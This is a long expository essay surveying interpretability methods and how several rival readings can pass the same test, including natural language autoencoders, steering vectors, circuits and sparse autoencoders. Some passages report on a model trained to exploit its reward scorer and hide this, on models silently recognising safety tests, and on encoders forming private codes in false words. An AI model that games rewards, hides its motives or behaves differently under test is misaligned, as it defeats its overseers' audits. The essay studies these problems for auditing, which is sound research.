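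They also edited descriptions to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", adjusted related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two resulting activations as a steering vector. With enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time.

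A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that an automated auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

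The verbaliser in this test began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had also learned about the scoring flaws, and its references to them might have come from that knowledge rather than from the activations. But an NLA for a later layer of the same model produced descriptions that included individual flaws and not the scoring system. Its verbaliser started with the same knowledge, so the difference in descriptions probably reflects what the two layers contain.

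Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model has recognised a safety test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response and counted a transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 counted as aware on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The measure rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

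The NLA can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model's written reasoning revealed it. This is partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention it. The lack of a mention is therefore weak evidence that something is absent, as is the lack of a deception feature in a sparse autoencoder.

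Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests where they had good reason to expect certain information in the activations. On these tests, the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

False claims about the text, however, were common and did not become rarer during training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's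 reasoning are much harder to check.

### Why false wording can pass

Suppose a model reads texts about dogs and texts about baking, with activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three NLAs describe them as follows:

| | Text about dogs | Text about baking | What the reconstructor has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First NLA | "dogs" | "baking" | "dogs" means (1, 0) and "baking" means (0, 1) |
| Second NLA | "baking" | "dogs" | "baking" means (1, 0) and "dogs" means (0, 1) |
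| Third NLA | "dogs and a king" | "baking and a king" | the same as the first, ignoring the king |

All three NLAs reconstruct both activations perfectly, so each has an FVE of 1. The second uses false words as a code. Its verbaliser swaps two words and its reconstructor swaps them back, which is the same freedom as inserting Q and its inverse into the two-weight network. The third adds a false detail that does not affect the reconstruction. Khashabi and colleagues found that a soft prompt could be read as almost any text without performing worse, and FVE likewise puts little constraint on the words.

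The warm start and the style penalty favour the first NLA. They act as assumptions about which language the verbaliser's descriptions are written in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on the exact wording, but weaker evidence against codes like the second NLA's. A French translation of "baking" has the same meaning, so a reconstructor that could process French could still map it to dogs.

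Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the 95.7% mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

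### Starting from false descriptions

Other researchers tested how much the warm start matters by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B from different sets of descriptions. In one experiment, every description included the same added sentence, which said that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps. The verbaliser could write at most 150 tokens, so a sentence that never varied took up space that could have held information about the activation.

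False statements that vary with the text were much harder to remove. The researchers had Claude write entirely false statements related to each snippet and used these for the warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the claims in each NLA's descriptions of 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly true claims.

| Descriptions in the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Truth score after warm start | Final truth score |
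|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one was about ten times as truthful as the other. Reinforcement learning made the false descriptions only slightly more truthful, and it made the ordinary descriptions less truthful. Any pressure towards truth from reconstruction was too weak here to make up for starting with false descriptions.

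The low scores make the false descriptions look less informative than they were. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, one of Claude's false statements was that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages, which still reveals that the text is about a craft. Claude also nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and that word matters a lot. When the researchers trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words and a roughly correct topic may therefore be enough for most of the score.

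The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, so a higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean more truthful descriptions across different models.

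### Changing one claim at a time

An overall score may not show which parts of a description matter. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of web text, produced by an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and left the rest of the description unchanged. If the reconstruction became noticeably worse, the claim was *grounded*, meaning that the reconstruction depended on it.

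The descriptions reconstructed the activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 4.2%, 2.1% or 1.6% of the claims were grounded, depending on how large a drop was required to count a claim as grounded.

This is a lower bound, because the test misses a lot. When checked on a topic the activation was known to contain, reconstruction identified it only 28% of the time. Redundancy could also hide a claim's importance. If three phrases in a description all suggest dogs, changing any one of them may have little effect, just as removing a single attention head can have little effect when its backup takes over.

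The words matter when taken together. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of its score, but masking all the content words left only 4%. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the text. Linear probes support this, since they recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the gist. Many of the details were probably not in the activation, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read, and the verbaliser filled them in.

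Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims. Both raised the score used in training, but the verbaliser had mainly learned to restructure its sentences, and the audit found no improvement in the claims themselves.

### Private codes

With real text, it is hard to know what an activation contains, so Dingeto trained small transformers on stories made from a template, with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA read an activation from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation could not contain the last two.

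In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA described it as a story in which Mia is at the market with a mirror, and later paints and finds a shell. This description scored 0.94.

| Claim in the description | Truth | Drop in score when the claim changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
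| shell | bead | 0.00 |

Three of the false claims matter, but the only true one hardly does. "Paint" matters most, even though the activation can't contain the activity. The verbaliser and reconstructor have evidently learned to use these words to pass on other information, as the second NLA in the toy example does with "dogs" and "baking". Dingeto calls this a *private code*, and found such codes in all five runs of standard training.

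To expose a code, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's descriptions. The share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

This test is harder to apply to a real model. The second reconstructor has to learn what words normally mean, which requires true descriptions. Researchers can generate as many of these as they need with template stories, but for a real activation the nearest substitute is text like Claude's guesses. If both reconstructors were trained on the same misleading guesses, they could share a code that the swap would not reveal.

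Dingeto's proposed solution changes the target model instead of the NLA. While the target model trains, small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from its activations, and their errors are added to its loss. This trains the model to keep those facts easy to read. In the template stories, new NLAs then described the chosen facts almost perfectly and developed no codes, and the model's predictions were almost no worse.

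The results were more mixed for the pretrained Pythia-160M. After the extra training, 44% to 46% of the words that the NLA reported were in the text, compared with 6% for a control model. But many of the words that affected reconstruction were still false, so the method only reduced the problem. When Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued training, the facts also became harder to read within a few hundred steps.

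Probes were more reliable than the descriptions. Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, which avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would cause. A probe on the specially trained model still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the control model did no better than chance. This protection covered only the words chosen in advance. It also concerns what an activation stores, which the model may not use.

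### The input, the verbaliser or the target model

A true description might still reveal nothing about the target model, because the verbaliser could be reconstructing the input text and answering from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using two older kinds of verbaliser. Patchscopes copies activations into another prompt, much as InSPEcT does with soft prompts, and LIT fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. The test questions were about facts such as a country's currency.

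| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Same model, given only the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

A model that was given only the input text did at least as well on average, so success on these questions is not evidence that a verbaliser extracts information from the activations that isn't in the text.

Li and colleagues then taught the target model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, which the verbaliser didn't know. When the names and facts were entirely made up, both methods scored zero. After the researchers taught the verbaliser facts of this kind too, it began to answer correctly. But it also did so with a target model that had not learned the facts, so the answers must have come from the verbaliser.

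An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model and shares its knowledge, so it is difficult to tell whether a description comes from the target's activations or from what the verbaliser already knows. Li and colleagues suggest using cases where the two models would respond differently to the same input. If the target's activations change the verbaliser's answer in such a case, the verbaliser is probably using them.

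Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used three fine-tuned versions of each of four open models that already had natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Each version had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave the three versions the same prompts, none of which contained any of these words, and described the activations with the original verbaliser.

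The verbaliser gave three different answers for the same text. At positions where the text was identical, its descriptions included the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, depending on the base model, and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. The difference must have come from the activations rather than the input or the verbaliser's knowledge, because both of those were the same in each case.

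In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and described the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

These results don't show that the rest of a description is reliable. When Gemma-3-12B was hiding "ship", one description correctly mentioned ships but also suggested that the text might continue with "opposite of a boat". A secret word is also an unusually easy target, because mentioning that one word counts as success. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a subtler test, in which the NLA has to reveal the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. A careful reader might guess this from the essay, so comparing the NLA with a model that sees only the text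 would be useful there too.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description may identify the right activation but be wrong about what that activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first claim alone. If we replaced the second claim with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, regardless of which claim was true.

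This distinction helps explain one of Anthropic's more encouraging results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, and that removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that we would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the right activation, since true claims are usually closest. The experiment also covered only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

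The steering experiments are stronger evidence because they test behaviour. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

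Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but argue that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. All three interpretations lead to the same prediction about which number the model will give, so an auditor could treat the choice between them much like the choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part".

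The choice matters more for awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing only how artificial a prompt looks could respond to Anthropic's experiments just as one representing a belief about being in a test would. The steering experiment somewhat favours the second interpretation, because its vectors came from prompts stating outright that the model was being tested. But the two interpretations could predict different behaviour when a real user's request happens to look artificial, a case auditors would care about.

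They recommend reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and treating claims about its role as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. To test such a claim, a researcher could edit it and run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

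Šekrst and Geld also argue that independent checks are unavailable where auditors most need them, because nobody knows the true goals of a model suspected of hiding them. Their own proposal suggests that this is too pessimistic, since an intervention can test what a claim predicts about behaviour without anyone knowing the model's goals in advance. However, it could not distinguish between two claims that predict the same behaviour.

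## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the ten cases, more than one answer passes the test researchers normally use. The cases differ in whether the answers contradict each other and in what it would take to choose between them.

| Case | What the search or training finds | Acceptance test | What can still vary | Do the readings conflict? | Evidence that separates them |
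|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompts that read as unrelated text | Vectors placed before the input | Task accuracy | The nearest-token text | Yes, if the text describes another task | Running the prompt on varied inputs |
| Other ways of putting a soft prompt into words | The same vectors, sometimes with a translator model | Match with a known description, or success as a prompt | How the prompt does the task | Sometimes | Tests for shortcuts and biases |
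| Unintelligible word sequences that act like ordinary prompts | A string of tokens | Similar probabilities for the same continuations | Most of the words | Unclear, since many strings keep some of the original meaning | Making the same change to both prompts |
| Different steering vectors with the same effect | A direction in activation space | Change in behaviour | The direction | Only if each is supposed to be *the* direction for a trait | New prompts, other strengths, limits on later neurons |
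| A small logic network with thousands of valid explanations | A circuit and its gates | Correct answers, or interchange intervention accuracy | Both the circuit and the gates | Some do, while others describe the same arithmetic | Interchange interventions, stricter rules for circuits |
| Matching any algorithm to any network | An alignment map | Interchange intervention accuracy | The algorithm | Yes, but a match through an unrestricted map means little | Simpler maps, new inputs, untrained networks |
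| Networks trained separately on the same task | The weights of each network | Correct answers | The internal algorithm | No, since each network can have its own | Probabilities, gradients, activations |
| Neuron groups and circuits in language models | A set of components | Behaviour with the rest of the model disabled | Most of the connections | Often not | Removing several circuits together |
| Sparse autoencoders that find different features | A dictionary of directions | Reconstruction and sparsity | Many of the features | Often not, since they can divide one subspace differently | More seeds, longer training, interventions |
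| Models that describe activations in English | A verbaliser and a reconstructor | Reconstruction | Many of the specific claims | Yes | Reading the input, changing single claims, steering |

### The general argument

The argument against interpretability that these cases suggest has three premises:

1. Different parameters or readings pass the method's acceptance test.
2. The method has no other evidence.
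3. The readings conflict, so they can't all be true.

If all three are true, we can't use the method to determine which reading is correct. To conclude that nobody can determine this, we would also have to show that no other method could supply the missing evidence.

Different answers pass the same test in every case, but sometimes only because the test is lenient. The unintelligible word sequences counted as matches even when they made a typical continuation about 80 times less probable. Some of the circuits behind the thousands of analyses of GPT-2 Small barely did better than guessing. A stricter test would rule out many of these competing answers.

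Researchers deliberately constructed other rivals, such as the soft prompts they trained to read as unrelated text. The evidence is more worrying for sparse autoencoders and for models that describe activations in English, because ordinary training produces autoencoder features that training with a different random seed doesn't reproduce, and descriptions with many false details.

The premise about evidence fails more often. Anyone can run a soft prompt and see what it does, and a researcher with access to the network can use interchange interventions to tell an OR gate from an AND gate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why different interpretations can fit the evidence equally well, because each reason needs a different remedy.

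One is *underspecification*, where many explanations fit the data equally well. Christopher Potts gives an example in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, his song about interpretability methods. A sparse autoencoder can represent a concept with one feature or split it across several, and the usual penalty is the same if the weights add up to the same total. Restricting which explanations are allowed can help, for instance by also limiting how many features can be active. But Potts points out that the features wouldn't be unique even with perfect reconstruction and a fixed level of sparsity.

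The other is *overdetermination*, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right answers when B is set to 0. A circuit with only B works equally well, and so does the circuit with both. Preferring small circuits makes the problem worse, because it rules out the only circuit that describes the whole network and gives no reason to choose between the other two.

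Two interventions are enough to rule out the circuits with only A or only B. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B would output 0. If we set B to 1 instead, the network again outputs 1, but the circuit with only A would output 0. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

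The premise that the interpretations conflict also fails in several cases. Alice and Bob described the same arithmetic in two ways, and two sparse autoencoders can divide the same plane along different axes. Finding the Clock algorithm in one network is also compatible with finding the Pizza algorithm in another. But in other cases the conflict is real. A soft prompt that sorts film reviews isn't an instruction to write a question, and a description that puts Mia in the market is false if she is in the forest.

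The roughly 45,500 readings of the small logic network differ in their gates or connections. Méloux and colleagues left out duplicates that differ only in whether high activations mean "true" or "false". Interchange interventions could still rule out some of the readings they counted.

The premises about evidence and conflict are hard to satisfy together. Two readings that conflict about what a network computes usually predict different results for some input or intervention, so an experiment could decide between them. If no experiment could, it is doubtful that they conflict about the computation, though they might still assign it different meanings, just as the translations "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" differ in meaning.

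Unrestricted alignment maps seem to be an exception, since they can make incompatible algorithms all match the network under every interchange intervention. But these matches can fail on new inputs, as they did when the test sentences used new names.

The argument is therefore strongest when evidence could in principle separate the readings but nobody has that evidence. For example, a model may behave differently on inputs no one has tried, or a description may include a claim about the model's reasoning that no one knows how to test.

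### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

Researchers had a similar argument in 2019 about attention weights, which determine how much a model takes from each word. People often treated these weights as a measure of how much each word mattered to the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance scores, and that very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions.

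Suppose a model scores a review by multiplying each word's value by its attention weight and adding up the results:

| Word | Value | The model's weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| moving | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| film | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both sets of weights give a score of 1.8, but they suggest different explanations for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this standard is too strict. Attention can provide one explanation even if it isn't the only one, so the existence of an alternative doesn't refute it. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and treated each weight as free to vary, even though a trained network might never produce the alternative weights.

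A fairer search trains a second network to match the first network's predictions with attention weights that are as different as possible. If the second network's predictions get worse quickly as its attention weights move away from the original ones, the original weights are hard to replace. Researchers can also measure how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs with different seeds to judge how large a difference is worth explaining.

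In the toy example, each side is right about a different claim. With the model's own weights, "brilliant" contributes 1.6 of the 1.8 points, and the alternative weights don't change that. But we can't say the review scored well *because* the model attended to "brilliant" rather than "moving", since attending to "moving" would have given the same score.

The dispute has continued. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that some formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect. They isolate the components of attention that are effective in a task and report that these play a causal role in predicting the output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) accepts the reply that attention is *an* explanation, and tests this by removing the sentences with the most attention from legal cases to see whether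 the predictions change. This test can show that the removed sentences matter, but it can't rule out that other sentences matter too.

The same distinction applies to steering vectors and circuits. Two different circuits in a network can each do a task, but they can't both be the network's only mechanism for it.

### Does a network have one true explanation?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that trained networks contain explanations for researchers to find. A network has to learn regularities in its training data to do well on new data, and its internal steps then amount to an implicit explanation of its answers. They call the ideal statement of these steps the *ur-explanation*. A researcher's explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful*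 to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer.

This standard would rule out many of the rivals in the table. A Clock isn't an explanatorily faithful account of a Pizza network, for example, even though both add correctly. But we couldn't use it to choose between Alice's and Bob's explanations, which fit the same activations.

The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* goes further and argues that the ur-explanation is unique. It adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. The paper argues that it would likewise be a miracle if a network made accurate predictions on new data without representing the real structure of its task, or if a researcher's explanation predicted the activations at every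 layer, and survived interventions, without roughly matching the ur-explanation.

Success can have other causes. Alignment maps can match an algorithm to an untrained network because gradient descent fitted the maps to do so. The argument is more convincing when an explanation correctly predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Even then, the argument supports only the claim that the explanation is roughly true, and two different explanations can both be roughly true.

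Williams and colleagues are pluralists, who think several explanations of a network can be correct. For example, sparse autoencoders may divide a concept into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the researcher's choices. Williams and colleagues would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose, whereas someone who thinks only one division can be right would see the variation as a failure.

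Pluralism works well for descriptions at different levels, but it doesn't make contradictory claims at the same level compatible. Méloux and colleagues compare their rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which they regard as positing different entities. The Lagrangian version describes motion in terms of velocities and the Hamiltonian version in terms of momenta, but their predictions are identical. Physicists can usually translate between the two and use whichever is more convenient, so this comparison makes underdetermination seem less of a problem. The comparison doesn't fit cases where one reading is false, such as a soft prompt that reads as an instruction for the wrong task.

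Pragmatists accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a model. Wu and colleagues took this approach when they defended interventions that might use dormant pathways. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail in real use. The steering vector that relied on a planted pathway is an example of an explanation that would pass the test but fail in use. Pragmatists can accept this objection and require explanations to work in the situations where people will rely on them, but they then need evidence about those situations.

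One could also use an explanation without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a scientific theory means believing only that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning right about what we can observe. A constructive empiricist could use a "deception" feature to predict a model's behaviour without believing that the model has a concept of deception.

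Van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate only if it is right about everything observable, including events that nobody has observed. If the "deception" feature stays inactive during a new kind of lie, the theory that it tracks deception isn't empirically adequate. The analogy with physics is imperfect, because a researcher with the weights can read every activation, including the feature's own, but can't directly observe whether the feature is one of the model's own units or what it means.

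These positions differ most about readings that no experiment could separate. When an experiment could separate them, people who hold any of these positions have a reason to want it. *Dead Salmons* argues that realists, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, need evidence that singles out that algorithm in order to recover it. A pragmatist may need the same evidence to know when an explanation will stop working.

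### Controls with untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for the number that would look significant by chance. Interpretability methods can produce similar false results by finding plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

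The paper's remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on many copies with random weights, then count how many copies score at least as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21 (just under 0.05) if none does and 2/21 (about 0.10) if one does.

The paper tests probes this way, using 100 random networks for each of three tasks:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against the random networks |
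|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer was significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | The final layers were significantly better |

In the first task, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. A researcher who compared them only with guessing might have concluded that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, even though probes on random networks gave similar results.

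A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because the test measures what the trained layers add. Embeddings already contain much information about parts of speech, and some of it remains after random layers. In the test with places, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%.

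Researchers can answer narrower questions with other controls, such as randomising one block of the network, rotating the activations at one layer, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained model. Each control removes a different possible source of the result, so the choice of control affects what a positive result means.

These controls would expose a non-linear alignment map that matches an algorithm to an untrained network. They would also cast doubt on labels for sparse autoencoder features that score equally well when the model's weights are random. But they can't show which of two readings is correct if both beat the control. They may also miss false readings that rely on something the model learned. For instance, the absurd algorithm in which a subject's gender determines the verb could pass because its map used the model's own directions for gender and number.

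### Uncertainty estimates

*Dead Salmons* also recommends reporting how much an explanation changes with new data, different seeds or other choices of analysis. This can reveal that a circuit depends on a particular sample of sentences, or that a sparse autoencoder feature appears with only one seed. Even for large models, this need not take much computation, because researchers can often reuse saved activations.

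But a method can give consistent results and still be wrong. Suppose a search for circuits in the network with neurons A and B always tries A first and stops when it finds a circuit that works. It will return A every time, whatever data we use, so its results will appear to have no uncertainty. The results show that A is sufficient, but not that B is irrelevant.

A better report would list every circuit that passes the test. Listing them all is easy with two neurons but impossible with the billions of parameters in a large language model. Researchers can instead sample different methods and settings, as Mahale did with GPT-2 Small, but the sample may leave out the method that would have found a better explanation.

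According to *Dead Salmons*, whether an explanation is unique depends on three choices: which questions it must answer, which explanations are permitted, and how the researcher measures errors. Adding questions can shrink the set of explanations that answer them all correctly but can't enlarge it, so removing questions can't make an explanation unique if it wasn't already.

Restricting the permitted explanations is different, because it can make one explanation fit best only by excluding better ones. A company could permit only a few favourable explanations of its model and truthfully report that one of them fits best. The company could still do this if it declared the restriction, but an auditor could then try the explanations it left out.

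### Matching claims to causal evidence

Another remedy is to make more modest claims. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question, which they apply to a model's refusals:

| Kind of question | Example | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Whether the model uses them |
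| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Whether other components can have the same effect |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused *this* prompt if they had been different? | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Evidence for an answer to one question in the table doesn't automatically support an answer to a later one. For example, labels for sparse autoencoder features are usually based on association. There is evidence that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not that the feature affects the model's behaviour.

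In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how they interpreted ordinary verbs. For instance, they counted "encodes" as potentially a counterfactual claim, although many researchers may mean only that a probe can recover the information. They see the result as a sign that the field lacks settled terms, not that its findings are unreliable.

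They also say that counterfactual claims are exceptionally difficult to establish because we need to know what would have stayed the same. This seems too pessimistic for claims about individual activations. Historians can't rerun a war with one decision changed, but researchers can change one activation and rerun the network on the same prompt. If they also keep any random choices the same, the weights determine the result.

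Counterfactual claims about *concepts* are harder to test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would have refused a request if it had represented the request as more harmful. They have to decide which activations represent harmfulness, and whether changing them should also change the model's estimate of the user's intentions. Different interpretations of the activations may give different answers.

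Matching claims to evidence would prevent many exaggerated conclusions, but we couldn't use it to choose between rival interpretations supported by the same kind of evidence. If two steering vectors work equally well, we can accurately report both results and still not know which direction, if either, the model normally uses.

### Which uses need a unique reading?

We can rely on a claim if it is true under every reading that might be correct. This is why we could say the two-weight network multiplies by six even though we didn't know its weights. How much underdetermination matters therefore depends on what we need to claim for a particular use.

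Steering requires only one vector that works where people intend to use it, so the researcher doesn't have to show that it is the only politeness direction. Having other vectors that work might even be convenient. The researcher still has to check for side effects and test the vector in new contexts.

A wrong reading also does little harm in debugging, because people can check the suggestions it gives them. For example, the descriptions that mentioned Russian led researchers to faulty training data, which they could inspect directly. If the descriptions had been wrong, the researchers would only have wasted some time.

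Other uses fall in between. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a binary classifier can tolerate any change of coordinates that preserves linear boundaries, while steering needs the right subspace for a concept, and editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the individual elements within that subspace. They leave it to experiments to determine how much precision each task requires. Removing an ability completely would be harder still, because a backup component could restore it after the main one was removed.

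The most demanding use is certifying that a model has no hidden aim. An auditor could do this without knowing which reading is correct, as long as none of the possible readings included a hidden aim. But the auditor would need to know that no possible reading had been missed, which may be as difficult as finding a unique one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that guaranteeing the safety of critical systems may require much more precise explanations than monitoring or steering do.

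Checking can also be expensive. A concept missing from one sparse autoencoder may appear in another, but Potts estimates that the training compute alone for reproducing Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders, would cost more than $200,000.

Finding a hidden aim is easier than ruling one out, because an auditor can investigate a suspicious reading with other methods. Finding nothing is informative only if the method would probably have detected a hidden aim had there been one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and uses a method that detects such aims 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim falls only to about 8.6%. With a detection rate of 95%, it would fall to about 0.6%.

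Auditors can estimate detection rates by planting aims in models. Anthropic did this and found a rate of 12% to 15% for auditors with a natural language autoencoder. The rate could be quite different for an aim that nobody planted, especially if the model represented it in a way the method wasn't designed to read.
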